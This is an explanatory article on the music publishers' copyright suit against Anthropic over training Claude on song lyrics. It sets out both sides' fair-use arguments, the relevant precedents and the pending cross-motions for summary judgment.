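# Fair use and the training of Claude on song lyrics: the music publishers' case against Anthropic

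## The lawsuit and the copyright law behind it

*Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* is a copyright lawsuit in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. A group of music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in October 2023. They object that Anthropic copied the lyrics of their songs to train Claude, and that Claude then gave lyrics to users. Anthropic's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US law that allows some copying without permission.

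Each side has asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule for it without a trial. She heard argument in San Jose on 21 October 2026 but made no ruling that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At a second hearing, on 30 October, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Reports up to early November mention no decision on fair use. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, from 4 November, concerns a second suit over more than 20,000 songs, not this one. *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026), an April post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, used two months from hearing to decision as a rough guide, based on two earlier AI cases. By that guide, a ruling would come in late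 December 2026 or slip into 2027.

### The parties and the 499 songs

Eight music publishers are suing Anthropic: Concord Music Group, ABKCO Music and six companies in the Universal group. Publishers sign songwriters, license their compositions (the words and notes of a song) and pass on the royalties. The recording of a song is separate property, usually owned by a record company. This case concerns only the lyrics.

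Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021, according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in an earlier case that authors brought against the company over books. The publishers put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in March 2026.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers base their claim on 499 songs, the "works in suit" identified in their amended complaint. Journalists tend to round this up, as Claims Journal (2025) did with "at least 500 songs". EconoTimes described the October hearing as a dispute about training on "millions of song lyrics", possibly because the publishers own or control rights in millions of compositions. The judge can find infringement only of the 499, but her reasoning would apply to other songs too, since neither side's argument depends on which songs are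 on the list.

### How training makes copies

Claude is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. To build such a model, a company collects an enormous amount of text and stores it on its own servers. Engineers then remove menus, other clutter and duplicates, and select the text they want to use. During training, the program predicts each fragment of this text from what precedes it, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make similar predictions more accurate.

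Training produces a set of numbers that encodes general patterns of grammar, fact and style. These numbers can also encode particular passages, especially those that appear often in the training text, as famous song lyrics may. The model can then reproduce those passages almost word for word.

Copyright law applies well before that point. A company that downloads a web page containing a lyric copies the lyric, and every cleaned or selected version is a further copy. Alsup described the same sequence for books. Anthropic scanned volumes it had bought, kept the files in a central library, and drew sets and subsets from it to train its models. The lyrics came mainly from the web. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own motion, which says that the company picked up the lyrics when it collected web text. The publishers therefore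 don't have to prove that the finished model still contains a song to show that training involved copying. They need that kind of evidence for a separate complaint about the model's output.

### From Nashville to San Jose

The publishers first sued in Nashville, Tennessee, where Anthropic (2024) filed its opposition to an early request for an injunction. According to Justia's docket for *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw signed an opinion there on 24 June 2024, and the California court received the case two days later.

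The first major dispute was over a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party while the case is still going on. Conventus Law explains that the publishers wanted Anthropic to maintain effective guardrails (filters and training that stop Claude from giving out copyrighted text) and to stop using their lyrics for training. Judge Lee refused to bar the training on 25 March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025), she called the scope of the request "elusive and poorly defined" because the publishers could not explain how many songs it would cover. The gap between their list of a few hundred songs and a catalogue of millions had already weakened their request. She also found that they had not shown irreparable harm, and remarked that they were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use was unsettled. Her ruling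 did not decide whether the training was fair use.

A day later she dismissed three of the publishers' claims. Two were for secondary infringement, in which a company is liable for an unlawful copy that someone else makes, either because it knowingly contributed (contributory infringement) or because it profited from infringement it had the power to stop (vicarious infringement). The publishers had pleaded both, arguing that Claude's users infringe when they obtain lyrics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that the publishers had shown neither that outside users infringed nor that Anthropic knew of any such infringement.

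The third claim concerned copyright management information, such as a song's title, its writer's name and the copyright notice. Federal law forbids removing this information to hide infringement. Hussain and Gordils (2025) note in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* that the publishers acknowledged that some of Claude's answers credited the lyrics, which was hard to reconcile with deliberate removal. The judge gave the publishers 30 days to amend.

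On 6 October 2025 Judge Lee let all three claims in the publishers' new complaint go forward. The complaint plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to get lyrics, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reported. The publishers' claim about copyright management information was now more specific. They alleged that Anthropic deliberately chose a text-cleaning algorithm called "Newspaper", which removed more of this information than the alternatives, so that Claude would not repeat it when users asked for copyrighted material. According to Dickstein and Perry (2025), in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, this allegation persuaded the court. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that Anthropic chose the tool for that reason.

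The publishers moved for summary judgment on 23 March 2026, and Anthropic answered on 20 April with a motion of its own. By Anthropic's account, the publishers dropped both secondary claims the night before. Anthropic still asked for judgment on those claims. A judgment usually ends a claim, while a plaintiff who withdraws one may keep the right to bring it again.

This late withdrawal is also part of the reason the hearing was moved from 15 July to 21 October. Judge Lee, on her own initiative, paused the case for 90 days to sort out the dropped claims and to coordinate it with two newer suits against Anthropic, one by the same publishers and one by BMG Rights Management.

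By then, people and groups who were not parties to the case had proposed amicus briefs, which are meant to inform the court's decision. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, whose author took part in one of the briefs for Anthropic, lists six. Two support the publishers and come from the Authors Guild and trade bodies for songwriters, record companies, book publishers and news media. The other four support Anthropic and come from copyright professors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two sets of technology industry groups.

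### Asking to win without a trial

Summary judgment is a decision by the judge alone. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows it when there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law entitles one side to win. If the parties genuinely dispute a fact that would change the outcome, the judge must leave it for trial. Courts often decide fair use on summary judgment because the parties may agree on what someone copied but disagree about whether the law permits it.

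Both sides have filed here, so their motions are called cross-motions. Each party argues that no trial is necessary on the facts as it presents them, but neither accepts the other's version or gives up its right to a trial if its own motion fails. Filing cross-motions therefore doesn't mean the parties agree that the facts are clear and only the law is left to decide. The judge must consider each motion separately and read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party opposing it. She can grant one motion, grant parts of both, or deny both and send the case to a jury.

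The two requests also differ in scope. The publishers want a partial judgment that Anthropic directly infringed the 499 works, in training and in Claude's output, and that fair use does not excuse it. They leave aside what they call a "long list" of Anthropic's other defences, and how much money it would owe. Anthropic wants rulings on fair use, on the output, on the two dropped claims and on management information. A complete win for Anthropic would therefore finish the case in this court, while a complete win for the publishers would leave the other defences and the amount owed undecided.

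Anthropic does not deny copying the lyrics for training. According to PayAuthors, the company counts them among billions of copyrighted texts that it used for training, and argues that the law allows this. The sides agree much less about the output. Anthropic argues that the person who types the request makes the copy, and that many of the examples came from people working for the publishers. A factual dispute is more likely to send the output claims to trial than the training claim, although the sides also dispute the training claim's market effects.

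### The four factors

American judges developed fair use over more than a century before Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The section lists typical purposes, including criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research, and gives four factors that a court must consider. No single factor is decisive. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, the leading Supreme Court case on fair use, Justice Souter (1994) wrote that courts must weigh the factors together in light of the purposes of copyright.

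The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A critic who quotes two lines of a song to criticize them has a different purpose from a company that prints the same lines on a T-shirt. The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Copyright protects a love song more strongly than a table of rainfall figures, because creative expression is closer than facts to the core of what copyright protects. This factor rarely decides a case, and it helps Anthropic little because lyrics are creative.

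Under the third factor, a court considers how much the copier took and how important that part was. *The Nation* magazine printed some 300 words from the unpublished memoirs of President Gerald Ford, a small fraction of the manuscript. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that those words were the heart of the book and that the use was not fair. But in 1984 the Court had accepted that viewers could record whole television programmes at home to watch later. The acceptable amount depends on the purpose of the use, which is the first factor, so the third factor partly depends on the first even though training takes in whole lyrics.

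The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. A website that posts complete lyrics without a licence may draw readers away from a licensed site, whereas the critic's two lines will not. Courts also consider the market harm that would result if everyone did what the defendant did. For a company whose product answers requests from the general public, this potential harm can matter more than any loss so far.

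Anthropic carries the burden of proof, because fair use is a defence to copying that would otherwise infringe. The publishers cite *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* on this point, a 2020 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee. To win its own motion, Anthropic must present evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could reject the defence. To defeat the publishers' motion, it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the defence. Thin evidence about markets could therefore hurt Anthropic, and *Campbell* contains a warning to that effect.

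### What "transformative" means

*Campbell* was also a dispute between a music publisher and people who had borrowed a lyric. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew recorded a rude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group offered to pay and to credit the writers, but the publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused permission. The group released the song anyway, and Acuff-Rose sued after the recording had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies.

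The trial judge granted summary judgment to the group. An appeals court reversed, largely because the parody was commercial. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It reasoned that a commercial purpose alone could not make a use unfair, because most of the uses that section 107 names, such as news reporting, are generally done for profit.

The lasting part of the opinion is its account of the first factor. Souter distinguished a work that merely "supersede[s] the objects" of the original, serving the same need in its place, from one that "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". He called the second kind transformative, a term he took from an article by Pierre Leval. A use can be fair without being transformative, but the more transformative it is, the less weight a court gives to other considerations such as commercial gain.

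The parody had a claim to Orbison's words because it made fun of them, but someone who borrows only to get attention, or to avoid the "drudgery in working up something fresh", has a weaker claim, perhaps none. The Supreme Court returned to this idea in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, and the parties here disagree about how much that decision narrowed it.

It is not obvious how to apply any of this to a language model. In *Campbell* the Court had two songs to compare. No audience reads a training copy, which is made to build a program that may later write computer code, a letter to a landlord or a chorus. A court might compare the lyric with either the program itself or what the program writes, and the right choice may differ from one act to the next.

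### Four acts to judge

The copying for training happens first. It consists of the copies on Anthropic's servers, and it falls under the copyright owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work. Anthropic defends this copying as fair use.

Reproduced lyrics are existing lyrics that Claude outputs word for word or nearly so. The publishers say their investigators obtained such copies for all 499 songs by asking for them directly, and further copies through dozens of less direct prompts. These outputs also involve the rights to distribute and display a work. The judge must also decide who made the copy, which is not in doubt for training. If the user did, Anthropic is not a direct infringer and does not need a fair use defense on this point.

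Mash-up lyrics mix recognisable parts of existing songs with other text. The publishers treat them as unlicensed remixes, which fall under the copyright owner's right to prepare derivative works, meaning adaptations such as translations and film versions. New text around a borrowed line may or may not give the line a new character. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that at the October hearing Judge Lee said mash-ups might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

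Synthetic lyrics are new words that copy no particular song. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its style or subject, so such a lyric does not by itself infringe anyone's song. The publishers say that Anthropic copied their songs to build a machine that competes with songwriters, and that its products dilute the market for human work. Synthetic lyrics are therefore evidence about whether the training copies were fair use, under the first and fourth factors.

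A judge can decide fair use separately for each act. In the books case, Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Judge Lee could likewise find that the training was fair use and that some of the output infringes. The publishers oppose separating the two. They say the output shows what the training was for, and their argument against fair use starts from that claim.

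## The publishers' case that copying the lyrics was not fair use

The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply lyrics, a service for which other companies pay them. They made this argument in a motion of 23 March 2026. The motion was first filed publicly with redactions, and the publishers refiled a fuller version on 22 September, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The motion came with a 47-page statement of 218 facts that the publishers call undisputed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026).

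### Infringement before any defence

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it holds the right and that the defendant did something reserved to the right's holder. It need not prove that the defendant meant to infringe or that anyone lost money. US law also allows the holder of an exclusive licence to sue, which helps music publishers because they own some songs outright and control others through contracts with songwriters. The publishers say they own or control valid copyrights in all 499 works.

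The publishers rely largely on Anthropic's concessions to prove the copying. The main one, by their account as quoted in Music Business Worldwide, is that Anthropic trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the works. The publishers add that Anthropic "does not deny" having their lyrics in its training data and that it never sought a licence from them. They say the lyrics came from Anthropic's own web crawlers and from existing text collections, including Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and The Pile, a compilation made for training language models. They also say both collections are known to contain unauthorised copies of lyrics.

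An admission about 100 songs does not prove that Anthropic copied the other 399, each of which has its own copyright. But under Rule 56, a judge may treat a fact as undisputed if the party opposing summary judgment does not properly contest it. The publishers also say that Claude gave their investigators lyrics from all 499 songs, which would be further evidence that the training text included them.

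The publishers argue that Anthropic itself is responsible for the lyrics in Claude's answers. Anthropic disputes this, but it has no similar argument about the copies on its own servers. So the publishers are close to establishing infringement in training, and the result there depends on fair use.

### The photograph of Prince

The publishers' main authority on the first factor is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a series of portraits of the musician Prince. Three years later *Vanity Fair* licensed one of them as a reference for an illustration, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Rules Andy Warhol Foundation Violates Copyright* (2023). The magazine paid $400 for a single use and gave the photograph to Andy Warhol, who used it to make the illustration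 and then 15 more pictures. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to run one of those 15, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received no payment or credit for it.

The foundation argued that Warhol's picture was transformative because it gave Goldsmith's photograph a new meaning, turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Seven of the nine justices rejected this argument. They accepted that Warhol had added new expression, but focused on the foundation's licensing of the picture to a magazine. According to The Art Newspaper's *Supreme Court rules against Andy Warhol Foundation* (2023), the Court found that the two images had substantially the same purpose, since both were portraits of Prince used in magazine stories about him.

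Under the Court's rule, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use if the later use is commercial and its purpose is the same as the original's or very similar, unless the copier has "some other justification for copying". A parodist such as 2 Live Crew has such a justification, but Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* notes that Warhol's foundation did not.

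The Court was also protecting the right to make derivative works. A film of a novel adds a great deal of new expression, but the film-maker still needs the novelist's permission. If new expression were enough for fair use, that right would be worth little. Four groups from outside the music business stress this point in support of the publishers: the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance, the scientific publishers' association STM and the Authors Guild. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) cites the Court's warning that "an overbroad concept of transformative use" could narrow the derivative right.

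### Claude as a supplier of lyrics

The publishers apply the rule by comparing Claude with LyricFind and Musixmatch, which pay them for licences to show people the words of songs. They say that when Claude gives someone the words of a song, Anthropic "provides the same service to its users as Publishers' licensees". They also describe synthetic lyrics as competing substitutes for the songs in the training data. On this view, the training copies and the output belong to a single use. The publishers cite internal records as evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to be able to answer requests for lyrics.

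The publishers also call the use plainly commercial. According to Music Business Worldwide, the motion puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $14 billion. Under *Campbell*, commercial use alone does not rule out fair use, but under *Warhol* it weighs more heavily against fair use when the new use and the original work have similar purposes.

The publishers also have a Ninth Circuit decision about lyrics on their side, *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), which they cite on four pages of their motion. Leadsinger sold a karaoke microphone that stored songs and displayed their lyrics on the customer's television. The court held that this display was not fair use. The decision helps the publishers most where Claude reproduces lyrics for a user to read, as Leadsinger's microphone did for its customers. It has less bearing on copies that stay on a server.

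The publishers use Anthropic's own evidence to argue that the exception for "some other justification" does not apply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a sworn declaration that the company has "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically, and that works of a similar type are "fungible" for the model's purposes. The publishers take this to mean that Anthropic did not need their lyrics. They add that the company cannot connect the lyrics in the training data with any of the outputs it calls transformative, such as computer code or scientific help.

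This is a clever use of the declaration, and since Anthropic has the burden of proof, the missing connection could hurt its case. But the argument may be too broad. A model learns from billions of texts, and hardly any one of them is necessary. If Anthropic had to justify each text by its own contribution, it could justify almost none, including the most factual ones. The publishers' position is more persuasive for lyrics as a category, because a company could leave out all lyrics and measure what the model lost.

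### A magazine licence and a training copy

The argument is weakest where it applies *Warhol* to the training copies. In *Warhol*, the disputed use was a picture that readers could see in a magazine, which could have run Goldsmith's photograph instead. Nobody outside Anthropic reads a training copy, and no one would use a licensed lyric site as a substitute for one.

The Court also kept its ruling narrow. The TMCA's *Supreme Court's Warhol Decision Transforms Law of Fair Use* points out that it considered only the 2016 licence to Condé Nast and expressed "no opinion" on whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures. Making the pictures is arguably the closer parallel to training, since both involve copying a work to produce something else. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that the Court had not even decided whether Warhol's image infringed Goldsmith's copyright, according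 to Jenner & Block's *Putting the Use Back in Fair Use*. He suggested that showing the same picture in a non-profit museum might well be fair. Under that approach a judge must first decide which use is in dispute, and the publishers and Anthropic disagree about that.

An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), is closer to the facts of training. Accolade, a games company, copied Sega's game programs in full to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Customers never saw those copies. The court held that this intermediate copying was fair use, even though Accolade later sold games that competed with Sega's. *Sega* binds Judge Lee, and the publishers' opening motion does not cite it.

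The Recording Industry Association of America and seven other music bodies support the publishers. In their *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that the defendant in *Sega v. Accolade* copied computer code to get at functional ideas, and did not take the sounds and pictures that made Sega's games creative. Lyrics, they say, are entirely expressive, and AI companies copy them for that expression. They also quote a Delaware federal court's 2025 decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a dispute over AI training, which rejected comparisons with *Sega* because the older cases were about code.

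This difference is real, because Accolade had to copy the code to get the facts hidden inside it, whereas anyone can read a lyric. But it does not settle the matter, because Anthropic says it was also seeking something copyright does not protect, the patterns of language. The judge would still have to decide whether training a model on lyrics takes those patterns or the expression itself.

The Association of American Publishers and its three co-signers argue that a model stores some of the texts it learns from, so the training copy is not just a tool that the developer uses and then sets aside. Their main evidence is *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), a study by Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale on recovering the text of books from commercial models. They conclude from it that there is "nothing transformative about making and storing copies of textual works".

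If Claude's internal numbers contain a song's words, the product contains a copy, and the comparison with *Sega* becomes much weaker. The study is about books, though, and showing that a model has stored one text does not prove it has stored another. For the 499 songs, the better evidence is the publishers' record of what Claude produced. The publishers also use that record to argue that Judge Lee should not follow the two 2025 rulings that favoured AI companies in disputes over training on books. According to PayAuthors, they say the authors in those cases showed no infringing output.

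*Warhol* therefore fits the output claim well, because a person wants the words of a song and Claude provides them commercially in place of a licensed site. For the training claim, the publishers also need the judge to accept their account of why Anthropic used lyrics, which is a question of fact that *Warhol* does not settle. The rule about shared purposes applies fairly strongly if she finds that Anthropic wanted a model that could supply lyrics, but it helps the publishers much less if she finds that lyrics were a small part of a general collection of text.

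### Creative works, copied whole

The publishers argue the second factor briefly because there is little to dispute. Lyrics are creative work at the core of copyright, as the Ninth Circuit recognised in *Leadsinger*.

On the third factor, the publishers argue that Anthropic uses "all or nearly all of each Work". Lyrics are short, and people often remember only the chorus, so even a partial copy may take the most important part. The argument is strong when Claude reproduces lyrics, because the user can receive the whole text and has no reason to look for it elsewhere.

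On training, the publishers face a contrary ruling in the books case, where Judge Alsup held that copying entire books was reasonable because training required it. Other courts have excused complete copies when the purpose called for them, as with search engines, which must copy a page to index it. The publishers' best reply again comes from Kaplan's declaration. If Anthropic says it has no particular interest in these lyrics, it will have trouble arguing that it needed every line of them. But this reply depends on the court treating lyrics separately from the rest of the training text. A judge who thinks the relevant purpose is training in general will probably see the third factor as Alsup did.

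### Copyright as a reward for human authors

Before turning to the four factors, the publishers argue more broadly that Anthropic's use of the lyrics is contrary to the purpose of fair use. Copyright gives authors a limited monopoly to encourage them to write more, and fair use lets other people build on what they write. Claude doesn't need a monopoly to encourage it to write, and the publishers reason that if fair use allowed a company to copy songs in order to generate replacements for them, the doctrine would discourage the authorship it is meant to encourage.

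The publishers support this with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author must be human, partly because the Copyright Act ties ownership and the length of protection to things that machines lack. For example, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifespan in that sense (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026, three weeks before the publishers filed their motion.

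The publishers cite *Thaler* alongside older disputes about non-human authors. One concerned a macaque that had taken photographs of itself, and another a book that its readers attributed to celestial beings. These cases are about who can own a work, not whether someone may copy existing works to build a machine. A rule that Claude cannot own a lyric doesn't make it unlawful to train Claude. *Thaler* also does not bind Judge Lee, and the Supreme Court did not endorse the decision by refusing to hear an appeal.

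The publishers' argument about incentives is stronger than the authority for it. In *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken* (1975), which the publishers also cite, the Supreme Court said that copyright's immediate effect is a fair return to authors, but its ultimate aim is to encourage creativity for the public's benefit. Anthropic relies on that second idea, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026), and says that blocking the technology would put authors ahead of the public. Anthropic's side also includes human authors, such as the programmers who write Claude's software and the people who use Claude to draft their own work. The publishers need evidence about markets to show that the copying leaves the public with less creative work.

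### What the publishers ask for, and what they do not

The publishers claim that Claude's answers replace licensed lyric services, that its synthetic lyrics dilute the market for human songwriting, and that Anthropic's unlicensed copying undermines the market for AI training licences. The two groups that filed supporting briefs concentrate on market harm, the fourth fair use factor. They argue that even a transformative use can be unfair if it damages a market that belongs to the copyright owner. Judge Lee could rule for the publishers on that basis without extending *Warhol* to training copies, but she would have to be persuaded of the harm.

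The briefs add legal argument and examples of licences, but they are not independent support. The Recording Industry Association of America and its co-signers disclose that some plaintiffs or their affiliates belong to two of the groups that signed their brief. Members of the four publishing and writing bodies sell licences to AI companies, and a ruling for Anthropic could reduce the value of those licences.

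In their motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say the case is "not a referendum on AI technology" and that they have licensed their works to numerous AI companies and expect to license more. They do not ask the judge in this motion to take Claude off the market. They say Anthropic could pay for a licence or stop training on their lyrics, which by its own account it does not need. They quote Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided a similar case about Meta and books in 2025 and called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology.

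The music bodies reject in advance the claim that licensing on this scale is impossible. They point out that record companies and streaming services already make agreements covering tens of millions of recordings, and argue that difficulty in licensing some works does not justify taking all works for free. They cite a 1991 decision against Kinko's, a chain of copy shops that sold photocopied course packs to students. The court rejected the argument that educational needs excused the copying.

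This answer works better for songs than for most other text. A few large publishers control millions of lyrics and already have systems for licensing them and paying royalties. Nobody can grant comparable permission for the countless posts, manuals and personal pages on the web, which are also copyrighted. If copying entire creative works to train a commercial model is not fair use, that rule is hard to confine to lyrics. The Association of American Publishers and its co-signers do not try to confine it, and they ask Judge Lee to consider how her decision would affect books, journalism and scholarship.

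## Anthropic's case that training on lyrics is fair use

Anthropic argues that lyrics were a small part of the text it collected from the web, and that it copied them to build a model that could handle language in general. It made this argument in its April cross-motion, which it corrected two days later, and again at the October hearing.

### Lyrics among billions of works

Anthropic starts from the size of its collection, which it describes as "billions" of copyrighted works. If that means at least two billion, the 499 works in the lawsuit are at most one in four million. Lyrics as a whole make up a larger share, because the publishers alone control millions of songs, but lyrics are still a small part of what people have written on the web.

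This proportion matters to the first factor because it is evidence of Anthropic's purpose in copying. A company that wanted to supply lyrics would collect songs and have little use for repair manuals or chemistry papers.

The size of the training collection does not help Anthropic on the third factor. Courts measure the amount taken against the plaintiff's work, not against everything else the defendant copied, so copying a complete lyric counts as taking the whole work. In its 1985 ruling on President Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court repeated Judge Learned Hand's remark that plagiarists cannot excuse themselves by showing how much of their work they did not copy.

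### Patterns of language as a new purpose

Songwriters write lyrics for people to hear, sing and read, but Anthropic says it used them to "help Claude understand human language", according to PYMNTS, citing a Reuters report on the filing. Training uses a song's words as evidence of which words tend to follow others. Copyright protects the particular words of a chorus, but not these patterns, grammar, rhyme or style.

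The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), A.I. Progress and NetChoice support this argument in the *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026). They add that an ordinary searchable database could have given people existing lyrics on demand with far less computing power. This is good evidence that supplying lyrics was not the main reason for building Claude. It doesn't rule out a lesser aim, and the publishers cite internal records to show that Anthropic had one.

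The groups rely on two lines of cases, the first of which concerns search. The federal appeals court in New York held that libraries could scan whole books to make them searchable, and that Google could do the same with tens of millions of books and show users short extracts. The Ninth Circuit twice excused search engines that copied photographs to display thumbnails in search results. In all these cases the copier took entire expressive works but used them to help people find things or learn facts about the works.

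The second line of cases concerns software. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google could copy thousands of lines of Oracle's Java code to build Android, its system for mobile phones, because programmers already knew those commands and Google was creating a new platform for their work. Two decades earlier, in *Sony v. Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit had allowed Connectix to copy Sony's PlayStation software to develop a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. The court accepted that Sony might lose sales to Connectix, but said copyright gave Sony no monopoly over the market for such devices. Together with *Sega v. Accolade*, the decision gives Anthropic binding authority that a company may copy a whole work internally while developing a competing product.

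Neither line of cases quite covers a language model trained on songs. Google's book search does not produce new books, and the court stressed how little of each book a user could see. The software companies built competing products, but the music bodies stress that those companies copied code. Anthropic copied expressive works to build a product that can produce expression of its own. It therefore needs to persuade Judge Lee to combine the two lines, as the judges in the two 2025 book cases largely did when they called training highly transformative.

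*Warhol* is the obvious obstacle, and Anthropic's supporters read it narrowly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that the decision was not a "sea change", because the Court reaffirmed both *Campbell* and *Google v. Oracle*. The industry groups point to a footnote in which the Court explained why Google had won and Warhol's foundation had not. Google put the code it copied into a "distinct and different computing environment", whereas the foundation sold a portrait of Prince to a magazine, just as Goldsmith had. On this reading, the first factor still depends on the purpose of the use, and a training copy has a very different purpose from a lyric sheet.

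### The comparison with a human reader

According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), Anthropic opens its motion by likening training to the way "a human learns from reading and re-reading" songs and other texts until they have absorbed the themes and style. It says the resulting model has "capabilities that stretch far beyond the text on which Claude was trained".

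The comparison with human songwriters helps explain why a new lyric by Claude need not infringe. Songwriters learn by listening to other people's songs. They pick up how a bridge works or how long a line can run before a singer needs breath, and nobody can charge them for using that knowledge. If a model extracts the same kind of knowledge, its owner has taken nothing that belonged to the publishers. Judge Alsup reasoned similarly in the books case, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

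The comparison between training and human learning is much less useful on the question of copying. The Copyright Act gives owners exclusive rights over particular acts, including reproduction, adaptation and public performance, but not reading, so a student who studies a songbook in a library needs neither permission nor a defence. The publishers' training claim concerns the copies on Anthropic's servers, and on their account making those copies is different from reading. A closer parallel would be a student who photocopied every songbook in the library to study at home. That student might have a good fair use argument, but would need one, and so does Anthropic. The comparison can help to show that Anthropic's purpose was legitimate, but not that its copying needs no defence.

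The publishers also object to the output of this learning. Their motion, as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes it as "digital facsimiles of human authorship" available "at the push of a button". A songwriter may finish a few hundred songs in a career, while a model can write for millions of people at once. Judge Chhabria considered this difference decisive in the Meta case and rejected the schoolroom comparison because of it. His objection concerns market effects, though, and does not affect the point that style and technique are free to learn.

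People who learn from a song can still be liable for reproducing it. In 1976 a New York judge found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although he accepted that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. ABKCO, one of the plaintiffs in the present case, later bought the rights to the older song. If Judge Lee takes the comparison between training and human learning seriously, it supports Anthropic on training and on wholly new lyrics, but not on reproducing existing ones.

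### The public as copyright's first beneficiary

Anthropic answers the publishers' argument about human authors with the Supreme Court's well-established principle that copyright serves the public first. The industry groups trace this principle through decisions from 1932 onwards, including a 1991 ruling that the effort of compiling a telephone directory was not enough to earn it copyright protection.

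In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told judges to "take into account the public benefits the copying will likely produce" when they consider market harm, the fourth fair use factor. Anthropic can therefore offer evidence of such benefits as part of its defence, and need not rely on a general appeal to progress.

Anthropic's supporters give examples of AI's benefits. The industry groups mention that NASA engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in December 2025 to plan a 400-metre route for the Perseverance rover on Mars, and that hospitals can use Claude to process medical records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation emphasises the benefits to disabled people, such as artists who cannot hold a brush but can describe a picture aloud. These benefits are real, but they come from AI systems as a whole. The benefit of copying the lyrics is the difference between Claude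 trained with lyrics and Claude trained without them, and examples like the rover route are weak evidence of that difference.

In response to the publishers' reliance on *Thaler*, which held that a machine cannot be an author, the same supporters note that the court expressly left room to protect works that people make with AI. The US Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 such works, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This is a fair reply to the claim that Claude's output has nothing to do with human creativity, though it is stronger for a songwriter who revises twenty drafts with Claude than for someone who requests a hundred songs and uploads them without reading them.

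Both briefs also cite earlier disputes over new technology. Film studios fought Sony's home video recorder in the 1970s and 1980s, lost in the Supreme Court, and then made a great deal of money from video. Portrait painters feared the camera, and the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in 1884. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that the Copyright Office would not register photographs before 1909, which is hard to reconcile with the 1884 case it cites. These examples show that copyright owners often predict ruin and are often wrong, but the examples are of technologies that won. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the file-sharing service Napster in 2001, and licensed online music later grew into a large business.

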